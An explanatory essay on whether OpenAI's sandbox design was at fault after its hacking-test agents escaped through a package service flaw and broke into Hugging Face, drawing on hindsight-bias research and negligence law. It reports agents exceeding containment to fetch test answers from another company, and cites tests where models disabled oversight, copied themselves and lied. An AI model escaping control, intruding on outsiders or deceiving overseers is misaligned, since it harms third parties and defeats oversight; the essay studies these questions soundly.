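# Foreseeability and hindsight in judging AI security incidents: when a sandbox design is at fault for an outcome nobody predicted

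## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands) left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the agents got out of a "highly isolated environment" through a previously unknown software flaw. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack* (solomonh) quotes a blunter account from Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security firm IANS Research: "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped."

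Both of them could be right about the facts. They differ on how to judge a safety design once everybody knows that it failed, a problem judges and psychologists had worked on for decades before any AI agent escaped containment. It became pressing for AI companies in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI's incident was not the only one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

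### Three readings of the same event

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick sorted the commentary by how people answered the question "How did this happen?" (*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). By her account, the enthusiasts answered that OpenAI's models are extremely good. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and so had the most reason to be angry, thanked OpenAI's team and found it "mind-blowing" that the agents had done it all autonomously. People who fear that AI could end humanity gave the same answer but drew the opposite conclusion. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, for example, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

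The remaining camp focused on the humans and held that the agents got out because OpenAI was bad at containing them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Klonick puts Williams in this camp too.

Her own conclusion is close to this last reading. She grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since they had warned of this scenario. But she thinks the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners, and that someone at OpenAI "left the door open". She therefore wants Congress to require incident reports and independent audits of containment, and to set liability rules for harm to outsiders, before it turns to a "kill switch" for over-powerful machines.

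Klonick writes that OpenAI "misconfigured" its containment, which would mean that a setting was wrong, such as an internet connection left open that somebody meant to close. But the day before her article appeared, OpenAI had added to its statement that the test environment gave no direct internet access, and that the agents had exploited an unknown flaw (a "zero-day") in another company's program. A burglar can get in through an open door or through a locked door whose lock has a hidden defect, but most people would blame the householder differently in the two cases. The readings are also compatible, because a very capable agent can get out of a mediocre sandbox, so admiring or fearing the agent doesn't settle how good the sandbox was.

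### What a sandbox is, and why the safeguards were off

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. In the US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox*, whose definition is older than today's AI, an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions the model decides on.

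Few sandboxes are sealed completely, because an agent with no tools can do very little. OpenAI's agents needed to install software packages, so the company let them reach one internal service that fetched packages from the public internet. The agents got out through that service. Arguments about a sandbox's design are therefore often about an opening that its builders made on purpose. Williams rejects the idea of degrees of isolation ("A system is either 'highly isolated' or it is not"). OpenAI's engineers clearly thought in degrees, since the company's technical report describes controls that balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

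OpenAI turned off the model's safeguards when testing it for hacking, to get what KQED calls "a true reading". A publicly released model has been trained to refuse many hacking requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor its activity and block what looks dangerous. With these safeguards on, a low score might mean either that the model cannot hack or that the safeguards stopped it from trying. OpenAI says it uses the result to decide which protections the model needs before release.

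That is a decent reason, but with the classifiers off, the sandbox has to stop behavior that they would otherwise help stop. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared this to putting a student in a room, telling the student to do bad things, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. In the same report, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because switching off safeguards is "a human decision". Cools is right, so any verdict on the sandbox has to take the missing safeguards into account, since a sandbox that is good enough for a model that refuses to hack may be inadequate for one instructed to hack.

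### Judging before and after the event

A before-the-event judgment (lawyers say "ex ante") assesses a decision using only what its maker knew or should have found out at the time. If you leave your umbrella at home after a dry forecast, you decided sensibly even if you get soaked, but you have less of an excuse if you never looked at the forecast. According to *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a psychology paper, the evaluator should count the information that the decision maker had "or failed to obtain". So a lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a flaw that a reasonable search would have found.

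An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the decision-maker's position would have recognised it as a real risk. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no sign can foresee that a customer might slip, without knowing which one. An outcome that nobody predicted can still have been foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what people should have recognised, not on what they actually thought.

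Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. For example, a football fan may claim after a loss to have known the team would lose, despite not having said so before the match. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) lists three components: people misremember their earlier forecasts as closer to what happened, come to feel that the event was bound to happen, and come to believe that they saw it coming. In one study the paper describes, people read about a hazardous stretch of railway track. Those who also learned that a severe accident had followed were more inclined to say they had foreseen it.

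Hindsight bias can also run the other way, which matters for what companies say about their own failures. Groß and Bayen report that people who imagined losing money on a risky share purchase rated the loss as *less* foreseeable afterwards than before. The suggested explanation is that "I didn't see it coming" protects people from blaming themselves when the outcome was partly in their control. The evidence for that explanation is mixed and comes mainly from made-up scenarios. Still, it is a reason to consider that companies' memories may be biased as well as their critics'.

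Outcome bias is the separate error of rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when one judges its risks to have been the same. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes the usual test, in which people rate a surgeon's decision to operate after reading either that the operation succeeded or that the patient died. Someone with outcome bias may accept that the odds were excellent and still mark the surgeon down, whereas someone with hindsight bias thinks the operation was always likely to kill the patient. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey established outcome bias in 1988, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* is a later attempt to repeat their experiment.

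Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reading a text message hits a cyclist. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, explains that the law does not expect people to behave perfectly, since someone liable for every possible harm might give up many useful but slightly risky activities. The chapter also notes that a judge or jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, and can only do so in retrospect. They must therefore judge what was reasonable before the event when they already know the outcome, and people who know the outcome are the most exposed to hindsight bias.

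Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives the example of a fire, started by lightning, that burns open a barn door. The animals get out and damage a neighbour's property, and their owner may have to pay. Foreseeability still matters earlier, when a court decides whether an activity falls under strict liability. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces a rule, from an influential American summary of the law, that reserves strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. An activity qualifies only if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk".

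### What "at fault" can mean

People who say that OpenAI's sandbox was at fault may mean that the company is legally liable, which is unsettled. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, doubts that a negligence claim would be easy to win, because OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" given what it knew. *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, leans the other way. It argues that disabling safety classifiers in an environment that "as it turned out" could not hold the models begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. But "as it turned out" relies on knowledge from after the event, which a court would have to set aside when deciding whether OpenAI's choice was careless at the time.

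The first lawsuit alleges much more than carelessness. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), a public-interest law group sued in September under California's unfair competition and computer access statutes. The group claims that OpenAI's people caused the break-in knowingly or in "willful blindness".

They may instead mean that the design is open to professional criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in an interview published by the AI Now Institute that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. This kind of criticism doesn't require a victim or a court. An engineer can condemn a balcony that has never fallen, even though nobody can bring a negligence claim until someone is hurt. A person can also be liable without deserving professional criticism. The farmer with the burnt barn door may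 owe his neighbour money even though no other farmer would think less of him.

Or they may mean only that the design was part of the cause. If you recommend a road to a guest and a tree falls on the guest's car there, your advice was part of the cause, but nobody would call it bad advice. LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists breach of duty and causation as separate elements of a negligence claim, and the injured person must prove both. Everyone, including OpenAI, agrees that OpenAI's package service was part of the cause.

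Williams's remark is forceful because it combines a claim about what caused the escape with a criticism of the builder. The agents' escape shows that the sandbox did not contain them. Concluding that "you failed to build the sandbox correctly" also requires a premise about what a competent builder would have done with the knowledge available. Williams may well have had such a premise in mind, and it may be true, but the escape alone does not establish it.

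### Three decisions that people judge as one

It is also unclear which decision is at fault. OpenAI designed a sandbox and chose which safeguards to switch off. Later, from May onwards, its staff saw signs that agents were misusing the package service and decided how to respond. After the break-in, it had to find out that its own agents were responsible and tell Hugging Face, which it did on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Different people may have made these decisions, and they had different information each time.

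Each decision must be judged separately, by what was foreseeable when it was made. A warning in June cannot make an earlier design choice any worse, although it can make continuing with that design worse. OpenAI's best-known admission shows how easily these two decisions can be confused. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This concession covers only the response to warnings, not the original design.

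Critics slip in the same place. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, conclude that these were "not unforeseeable 'escapes'". Most of the evidence they set out just before that is a timeline of alerts and of what OpenAI did after each one. It bears heavily on whether the company should have stopped the tests, and much less on whether the sandbox was a reasonable one to begin with. (They do add that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some workloads, which is a point about design.)

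Notice to the victim is even further removed from the question of fault. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* sensibly treats it as a separate legal question from liability, since how quickly a lab tells the victim doesn't show whether it designed the sandbox carefully.

### Which event was foreseeable?

Even if all this were settled and we only had to decide whether the designers should have foreseen the July break-in, it would still matter how we described the break-in.

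Described in fine detail, the event sounds like a freak accident. Agents found a flaw in one particular package service that the service's maker did not know about, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and went in to get them. Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models*, a lawyers' commentary, says that no one had anticipated this way out or expected the answers to be on somebody else's system.

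In broad terms, an agent whose job was to hack, with its safeguards off, reached the internet and did harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls this "the world's most predictable thing", responding to a report that this was the first incident OpenAI's chief executive had felt "viscerally". Earlier tests by Apollo Research, recalled in Fortune (2026), support that view. In them, several leading models that were strongly instructed to pursue a goal tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers. One copied what it believed to be itself to another server and then lied about it.

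Either description, taken to its extreme, decides the case before anyone has looked at the design. No accident is foreseeable in every detail, and the broad outcome is foreseeable for any sandbox, because people build sandboxes in case a program tries to reach something outside. OpenAI's report lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks that its controls addressed. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) reports that critics have complained for more than a century that a court can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on "how one tells the story".

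## The flood experiment: how much knowing the outcome changes a verdict

People who agree on how to describe an accident can still disagree about whether it was foreseeable if some judge before it happens and others judge afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured that disagreement in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They gave two groups of students nearly the same evidence and asked one group whether a city should pay for a safety precaution, and the other whether the city had been negligent in not paying for it.

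### The bridge and the bakery

In their story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in those months, so the only reason to have an operator then is that ice or debris could catch under the bridge, dam the river and cause a flood. An operator could watch the weather and raise the bridge in time. The story draws on a real accident in Buffalo in 1959. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* recounts how two drifting ships hit a bridge before its tenders, who arrived late, could lift it. Ice piled up behind the ships, and the river flooded for miles.

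Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour recording with slides. The recording was of a planning committee's hearing, held before the city had decided, for 25 of them and of a trial for the other 51. Those who heard the trial learned that the city had decided against an operator, that a barge had broken loose in the first winter and lodged under the bridge, and that the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The same actors played matching roles in both versions, and six witnesses gave the same testimony in the same order.

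That testimony was mixed. A meteorologist said the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer warned about ice, debris and loose boats. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired inspector claimed to have seen four or five in forty years but couldn't say when.

The instructions defined "reasonable care" using a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the break-even probability was 10%. Anyone who put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10% had to call for the operator or, in the trial, hold the city liable. The trial judge also told the trial group to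 use only the information available when the city made its choice.

Of the participants who did not know about the flood, 6 of 25 (24%) wanted the city to hire the operator. Of those who knew, 29 of 51 (57%) said it should have hired one. Most of those who knew therefore faulted a choice that about three-quarters of the others would have made. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. A standard calculation from these counts puts the true gap between about 11 and 54 percentage points.

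Which group was closer to the truth? Philip Peters, a law professor at the University of Missouri, points out that researchers have not tested this (Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*). Five dangerous years in sixty is about 8%, and high water would not have flooded the bakery unless something also jammed under the bridge. That favours the committee, though not decisively, since the bridge was new and the old records could not show what it added to the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski themselves allow that people may underestimate whatever hasn't happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. Even then, the trial group would be holding the city to a standard that did not look right to reasonable people at the time. (Whether a bad outcome can be a good reason to raise one's estimate is a separate argument.)

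About half of the trial group heard warnings about hindsight. The judge asked them at the start and again at the end to consider how events could have turned out differently, and also reminded them at the end that hindsight is 20/20. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine a winter without a flood and an operator sitting uselessly in a booth. Of the 25 participants who heard these warnings, 14 (56.0%) found against the city, compared with 15 of the 26 (57.7%) who heard none.

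That result is discouraging, but the evidence is weak. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect the effect of a warning that cut adverse verdicts by 20 percentage points.

Among participants who reached the same verdict, knowing about the flood made little difference to their probability estimates. Those who didn't know about it and wanted the operator put the yearly risk at 15.9% on average, while those who knew and blamed the city put it at 17.8%. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some participants may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. If so, the experiment still shows that knowing about a flood changes verdicts, but it is less clear that it does so by changing how likely the flood seems.

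### How the past comes to look inevitable

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who first described hindsight bias in 1975, called it "creeping determinism". Peters summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who learn an outcome build the story backwards from it. Once they know a company went bankrupt, they pick out the facts that lead to bankruptcy and then have trouble seeing how it could have survived.

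In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic tested this with short descriptions of scientific studies, such as one in which researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical and it either strengthens or weakens. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reused four of these descriptions with 90 people from psychology courses at Heidelberg. Participants who did not know the outcome gave it an average probability of 49.8%. Those who were shown it gave it 58.9%, although they were told to answer as if they didn't know it.

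The nine-point shift is in probability estimates, while the 33-point gap in the flood experiment is in verdicts. A small change in probability can flip many verdicts if people's estimates lie close to the cut-off. Estimates in the flood experiment did lie close to it, since the cut-off was 10% and the two most common answers were 5% and 15%.

Both experiments test only one of the three components of hindsight bias, the sense that the event was bound to happen. The other two are distorted memory and the sense that the event was foreseeable, and researchers test them differently. They might test memory by asking people how many letters the Arabic alphabet has, telling them the answer is 28, and then asking them to recall their original guess. People tend to remember a guess closer to 28 than the one they made. Researchers test the sense of foreseeability by asking people whether they had known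 how things would turn out.

The components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. Groß and Bayen had 91 people judge sixteen everyday situations before and after hearing how they ended. Participants' memories of their own forecasts shifted about 7 points towards the outcome on a 100-point scale. Yet they rated the outcome 8.5 points less inevitable and 12.6 points less foreseeable than they had before hearing it. One likely reason is that the stories did not explain their endings, since an outcome seems more inevitable when people can see what caused it.

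This matters for AI incidents because a technical report on an escape explains its causes, often in great detail. Someone who has followed the agents step by step from the package service to Hugging Face's systems may find the result more inevitable than someone who only heard that it happened. Animated reconstructions of traffic accidents seem to have a similar effect. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes a 2006 study in which the animations produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text with a diagram.

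### Outcome bias, and whether experts escape it

According to Peters, Baron and Hershey told all participants in their original 1988 surgeon experiment that 8% of patients die from the operation, a type of heart bypass. Participants who learned that the operation had succeeded still rated the decision to go ahead significantly more favourably than those who learned that it had failed.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments, with 2,043 people, on how the two biases are related. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she skips the flood barriers and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others read that a sudden flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood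 had been more likely, and they rated the farmer as more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment.

The outcome affected blame almost entirely by changing how likely people thought the flood had been. Those who thought it likelier also thought the farmer should have seen it coming. This supports the explanation that the flood experiment left open. But about two-thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct, meaning that people wanted to punish the farmer more because workers had died, however likely they thought the flood had been.

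Kneer and Skoczeń then showed both endings together to the same people. About four in five now gave the lucky and unlucky farmers the same negligence ratings, and probabilities within five points of each other. Only about half gave them the same punishment. So most people, on reflection, don't think the outcome should affect a judgment of negligence, and when it does, they are making a mistake by their own standards. Many do think it should affect punishment. The view that OpenAI owes more because the break-in was serious may therefore be a considered one, but the view that the sandbox design was more careless for that reason probably isn't.

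Professional training gives little protection against hindsight bias. In a 1988 study that Peters reports, physicians and medical students ranked possible diagnoses for real cases. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't. Another research team asked anaesthetists to review 21 cases, telling some that the patient's injury was permanent and others that it was temporary. Their judgments that the care had been appropriate dropped by 31% when they were told the injury was permanent. A 2001 study that Conklin quotes found that judges showed hindsight bias "to the same extent as mock jurors".

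None of these professionals were security engineers, but security engineers probably make the same error, since doctors and judges make it even in their own specialities.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to help much. In 1977 Fischhoff told participants that people exaggerate how much they would have known, and asked them to do everything they could to avoid this. According to Peters, the warning made no significant difference.

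Conklin suspects that such warnings come too late, after people have already absorbed the outcome. He recruited 132 people online and gave each one of two short cases. In one, a student playing a prank with a fake gun gives his roommate's grandfather a heart attack. In the other, people who attended a fiery political rally kill two congressmen. Half the participants first read an explanation of the bias and an instruction to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome would. On average, they put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for those who read no warning.

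The trouble is that nobody in this experiment judged the cases without knowing the outcome. If such people would have said 42%, the warning worked perfectly, but if they would have said 55%, it replaced one error with another. The paragraph told participants that people tend to overestimate, and they may simply have lowered their answers. There is also some evidence against the idea that timing is the key. Salmen and colleagues explained hindsight bias to all their participants before showing them anything else, and the nine-point gap appeared anyway. (They had no unwarned group, so the gap might have been larger without the explanation.)

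Forceful appeals to fairness have worked better against hindsight bias. Peters considers a 1998 mock trial by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington the most promising evidence of this kind. Knowing the outcome raised judgments of negligence from 29% to 57%, close to the figures in the flood experiment. The figure was only 37% when the defence lawyer's closing speech accused the other side of wanting jurors to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and urged them not to second-guess the defendants.

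Making people consider a different outcome has a better record of reducing hindsight bias than warnings do. In one study that Peters describes, members of an Arizona jury pool rated a company's auditors at 4.91 on average when they didn't know what had happened to the company, and at 2.97 when they knew it had gone bankrupt. A third group knew about the bankruptcy but also had to consider how the company might have survived, estimate the chances of that, and supply an alternative of their own. Their average rating was 4.21, so about two-thirds of the bias had disappeared. Kneer and Skoczeń used a simpler method, printing both possible endings and then saying which one had happened. The differences in perceived probability and negligence shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

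Conklin cites a study of practising state judges in which this method made no difference. The method can also overcorrect. In an experiment that Peters reports, people who explained several alternative outcomes gave lower estimates than people who had never heard the real one. A reviewer who thinks of enough ways a sandbox might have held could likewise become too lenient.

Kneer and Skoczeń also tested whether having people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome would reduce the bias, and it helped little. Knowing the outcome had shifted people's view of how likely the flood really was by 0.66 standard deviations, and it still shifted that view by 0.57 among people who had already given an estimate. When the researchers pooled this with a second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, they found no significant reduction in the effect on negligence or blame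 either. A lab's staff may therefore judge themselves no more fairly for having written down a forecast, but the forecast is still worth having because it shows other people what the staff expected at the time.

The most effective remedy in these experiments was an expert witness who said that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Ratings of negligence then no longer differed significantly between the two endings, though a small gap in blame remained. More than half the participants still put the chance above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń caution that an expert with this much influence over a verdict has to be chosen carefully. They could also make sure the expert's figure was correct, since they wrote the story. A real expert usually estimates the chance after the accident and may be as biased as the doctors above.

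Salmen and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. They asked the same participants the same question again, this time on a page that did not show the outcome. Estimates dropped from 58.9% to 49.2%, about the same as for people who had never known the outcome, even though the participants still remembered it a minute later. The researchers think people take an outcome printed next to the question as a hint that they should use it. Two weeks later, participants averaged 54.2% if the outcome had been hidden when they last answered, and 63.2% if it had been shown. These were low-stakes questions about invented research, but the result suggests that people tend to keep to their most recent answer, and that it is better not to ask for a verdict straight after describing the disaster.

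### Doubts about real trials

Peters accepts that the bias exists, but he objects that legal scholars were already using the experiments to argue for rules that favour defendants, even though nobody knew how large the bias is in a real trial.

Jurors in a real case have more reason to be careful than students paid $5. They hear far more evidence, have to explain themselves to each other, and listen to a defence lawyer who tries to make other outcomes seem possible. In a few studies, discussion in groups of three to five slightly reduced hindsight bias.

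Peters also argues that other features of the system already help defendants. Four out of five jurors in a Delaware survey thought people are too quick to sue. In one review of malpractice cases, defendants won 58% of the verdicts in cases that the insurer's own consultants had called indefensible. Most victims also never sue. A New York study found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. If hindsight bias partly offsets these advantages, removing it alone could leave careless people with even less reason to take care.

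This is a good argument against rewriting the law because of a few experiments, but a weaker one for the soundness of any particular verdict. A city that loses because of hindsight is not treated more fairly because other victims did not sue. More evidence does not always help either. Peters reports that extra information explaining a bad outcome makes the bias worse, while information about alternatives reduces it. Kamin and Rachlinski add that most civil suits settle before trial, so lawyers and clients often effectively decide them, judging alone without a jury's discussion to correct them.

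### From a drawbridge to a sandbox

Most of the safeguards Peters lists are missing when people react publicly to an AI incident. Commentators on the Hugging Face break-in heard no defence lawyer, had no fellow jurors to persuade, and knew the outcome before they knew much about the sandbox. This made them more like the students in the experiment than like real jurors. People inside a lab know more, but they may play down how foreseeable their own failure was, as did the people who imagined losing money on shares. Groß and Bayen mention a study of real losses, in which laid-off factory workers showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept their jobs.

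The size of the effect may not carry over to AI security incidents. The figures of 24% and 57% come from a case with agreed costs for the precaution and the accident, and a 10% probability threshold. Nobody has sixty years of records on AI agents in sandboxes, and no expert can testify that the chance of a particular escape was 5%.

The flood experiment may also understate the problem. The planning committee was already discussing the bridge operator, so both groups judged a precaution that somebody had proposed in advance. After an escape, reviewers often learn from the escape itself which precaution would have worked, but the designers had to pick it out of a long list of options, each with its own drawbacks. A fair reviewer would need to ask whether a competent designer would have picked that one, and none of these experiments test how well people can judge this.

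Security reviewers can settle some questions without estimating probabilities, such as whether the builders had installed the available updates or followed rules that the company wrote before the test. For this reason, Rachlinski later recommended that courts rely more on standards set before the accident. Peters replies that an industry's customs can be bad, and would rather let juries hear about them and decide how much weight to give them.

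Early research on how people judge AI failures does not yet show how much hindsight affects their judgments. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI's developer as more blameworthy than its user or the AI itself, and as better able to foresee the harm. These ratings compare the three parties, but measuring the effect of hindsight would require comparing the judgments of people who know about the harm with those of people who don't.

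*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find triggers of cognitive bias in news articles, lists signs of hindsight bias, including the selective citing of early warnings and the phrase "they should have known". That phrase doesn't prove bias on its own, because a court in a negligence case has to decide whether the defendant should have known. The benchmark's definition allows for this by exempting articles that acknowledge how uncertain things were beforehand. To qualify, a critic of a sandbox would have to say what else looked likely to go wrong at the time and why this risk deserved attention ahead of the others.

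Researchers could also repeat the flood experiment with a real sandbox. They would give its design documents, mixed in with those of designs that held, to engineers who don't know its history, and ask which designs they would approve. (In 1998 the legal scholars Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed something similar for trials, in which jurors would say which choice the defendant should have made without yet knowing which one the defendant did make.) The most famous incidents are too well known for this, but it might work for lesser-known ones. If most of the engineers approved the design that failed, its critics would have to explain what the engineers missed. If most rejected it, the lab could hardly blame the criticism on hindsight.

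## When a bad outcome is real evidence of a bad design

Hiding the outcome from reviewers, as that experiment would, protects them from hindsight bias but also withholds useful information. Someone whose toaster explodes has good reason to think it was more dangerous than it looked. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts often discard good evidence by refusing to consider how a decision turned out.

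### The unarmed driver

In the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer approached a stopped car whose passenger matched the description of a robber. The officer said that the driver, Ronald Sherrod, reached quickly into his coat as if to draw a weapon. The officer shot Sherrod dead, and a search found no weapon. A jury that knew this awarded Sherrod's father more than $1.6 million. In 1988 an appeals court threw out the verdict by eight votes to three because the jurors had known that Sherrod was unarmed, which the officer did not know when he fired.

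That looks like a good example of judging a decision by what was known before the event, but the jurors also knew less than the officer, since they hadn't seen the movement. They had only witnesses' conflicting descriptions of it. A man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one, so the missing gun was evidence about what the officer had actually seen. Wittlin sides with the dissenting judges, who argued along these lines.

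Most courts have since followed the majority in suits against the police. Yet for more than a century, when a homicide defendant has pleaded self-defence, courts have let jurors hear that the victim was unarmed. Wittlin suspects that judges are deferring to the police and calling it a rule about relevance. Contract law has a similar split. Parties often agree in advance on what one of them will pay for breaking the contract, and the sum usually has to be a reasonable forecast of the loss. Some judges compare that forecast with the actual loss, while others refuse to.

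Wittlin's test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome on one side's account of the facts divided by its probability on the other side's. If the ratio is one, the outcome supports neither side, and the further the ratio is from one, the more the outcome should count as evidence. A worse outcome isn't always stronger evidence. A sponge left inside a patient may do less harm than a fatal heart attack after surgery, but it is better evidence of malpractice because careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind. For the same reason, an escape through an internet connection that somebody forgot to close is probably stronger evidence of carelessness than an escape through an unknown flaw, regardless of which does more damage.

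An outcome is evidence only about facts, however. Suppose a father who manages his children's savings puts half the money on black at roulette. Anyone can work out that he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so the result of the spin is no further evidence about the risk he took, and whether he was prudent is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's decision to let its agents install software packages was partly a judgment of this kind. The escape may be evidence that the risk was larger than the company thought, but it isn't evidence about how much risk was worth taking for a more realistic test.

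A large risk also doesn't prove that the designers should have known about it. To reach that conclusion, Wittlin also requires that their error in estimating the risk make it more likely that the estimate was unreasonable. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry. If the cause was something no meteorologist could have predicted, the dry day is not evidence that the forecast was unreasonable. If nobody knows the cause, it may be weak evidence. An unknown flaw is like the unpredictable weather, except that designers can expect *some* flaw to exist without knowing which.

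The participants in the flood experiment could not use this defence. They had heard the same testimony as the committee, so the flood was not evidence of what the city had known. It did justify a somewhat higher estimate of the risk, but adding one bad year to the meteorologist's count only raises it from five in sixty (8.3%) to six in sixty-one (9.8%). Participants in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) could not use the defence either, because they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

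### One careless sandbox in five

An invented example makes the legitimate inference easier to see. Suppose that one sandbox in five is careless and fails with probability 20%, while the rest are careful and fail with probability 1%. Of 1,000 sandboxes, 200 are careless, and 40 of those fail. The other 800 are careful, and 8 of those fail. So 40 of the 48 failures happen in careless sandboxes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum with fractions:

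P(careless, given failure) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.040 / 0.048 ≈ 83%

Someone who knows only that a sandbox failed should therefore raise the probability that it was carelessly designed from 20% to about 83%. They should also raise their estimate of how likely it had been to fail. Before the failure, that estimate was 4.8%, averaged over careful and careless designs. Afterwards it is 16.8%, because the design was probably careless. A psychologist who compared only those two estimates might well diagnose hindsight bias.

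But the reasoning leaves the 20% and the 1% alone, and changes only the view of which kind of sandbox this was. Hindsight bias inflates the 1% itself. A biased reviewer might study the plans of one of the eight careful sandboxes that failed, understand them perfectly, and still conclude that such a design had always had a 10% chance of failing. The reviewer would then condemn the builders for accepting a risk ten times larger than the one they took. (Oddly, a true failure rate of 10% among careful sandboxes would make a failure weaker evidence of carelessness, since only 40 failures in 120 would then come from careless ones.)

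The 83% also depends on how common careless sandboxes are. If only one in fifty is careless, a failure raises the probability of carelessness to just 29%. Nobody has counted careless sandboxes, and legal scholars disagree about what probability jurors should start from even in ordinary cases. Judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng would have jurors begin a civil trial at even odds, so that neither side has an advantage. Wittlin would prefer that they start from the actual rate of carelessness and then take the accident into account.

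### When investigators can read the plans

Now suppose investigators can classify 99 sandboxes in 100 correctly by reading the design documents, and they judge this one careful. The chance that it is actually careless is then about 0.25% before the failure and about 5% after it, compared with 83% after the failure without the documents. This assumes that the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to which sandboxes fail. If they could classify only 95 in 100 correctly, the chance after the failure would be about 21%. If the documents left no doubt, the failure would add no information about whether the design was careless.

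*Hindsight Evidence* makes the same point about witnesses. Testimony that the red car ran the stop sign may be very valuable, but not if there is a video of the accident.

Jake Williams inferred from the escape at OpenAI that the sandbox was badly built. That is therefore a reasonable provisional guess for someone who has not seen the plans, but it should carry less weight as the plans become known, even if they confirm it. A lab that keeps its design documents secret has little ground to complain when outsiders judge the design by the escape alone. Wittlin expects a similar pressure in court, where admitting the outcome as evidence gives defendants a reason to produce better evidence.

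### Rational hindsight and the careful builder

Suppose a court had no documents and reasoned as above. In a civil case it normally has to find only that negligence is more likely than not, so all 48 builders whose sandboxes failed would lose, including the eight careful ones. The court would have calculated correctly and without hindsight bias, but its negligence rule would work like strict liability.

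In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) raises a general economic objection to this kind of rational hindsight. Pelled assumes that courts are rational and can correct for any systematic error in their evidence, because they know how it tends to mislead them, but that they cannot observe conduct exactly. Even a police radar that is right on average misreads the speed of some cars. Pelled asks how people will behave if they know that courts make such errors, focusing on conduct that varies by degree, such as driving speed.

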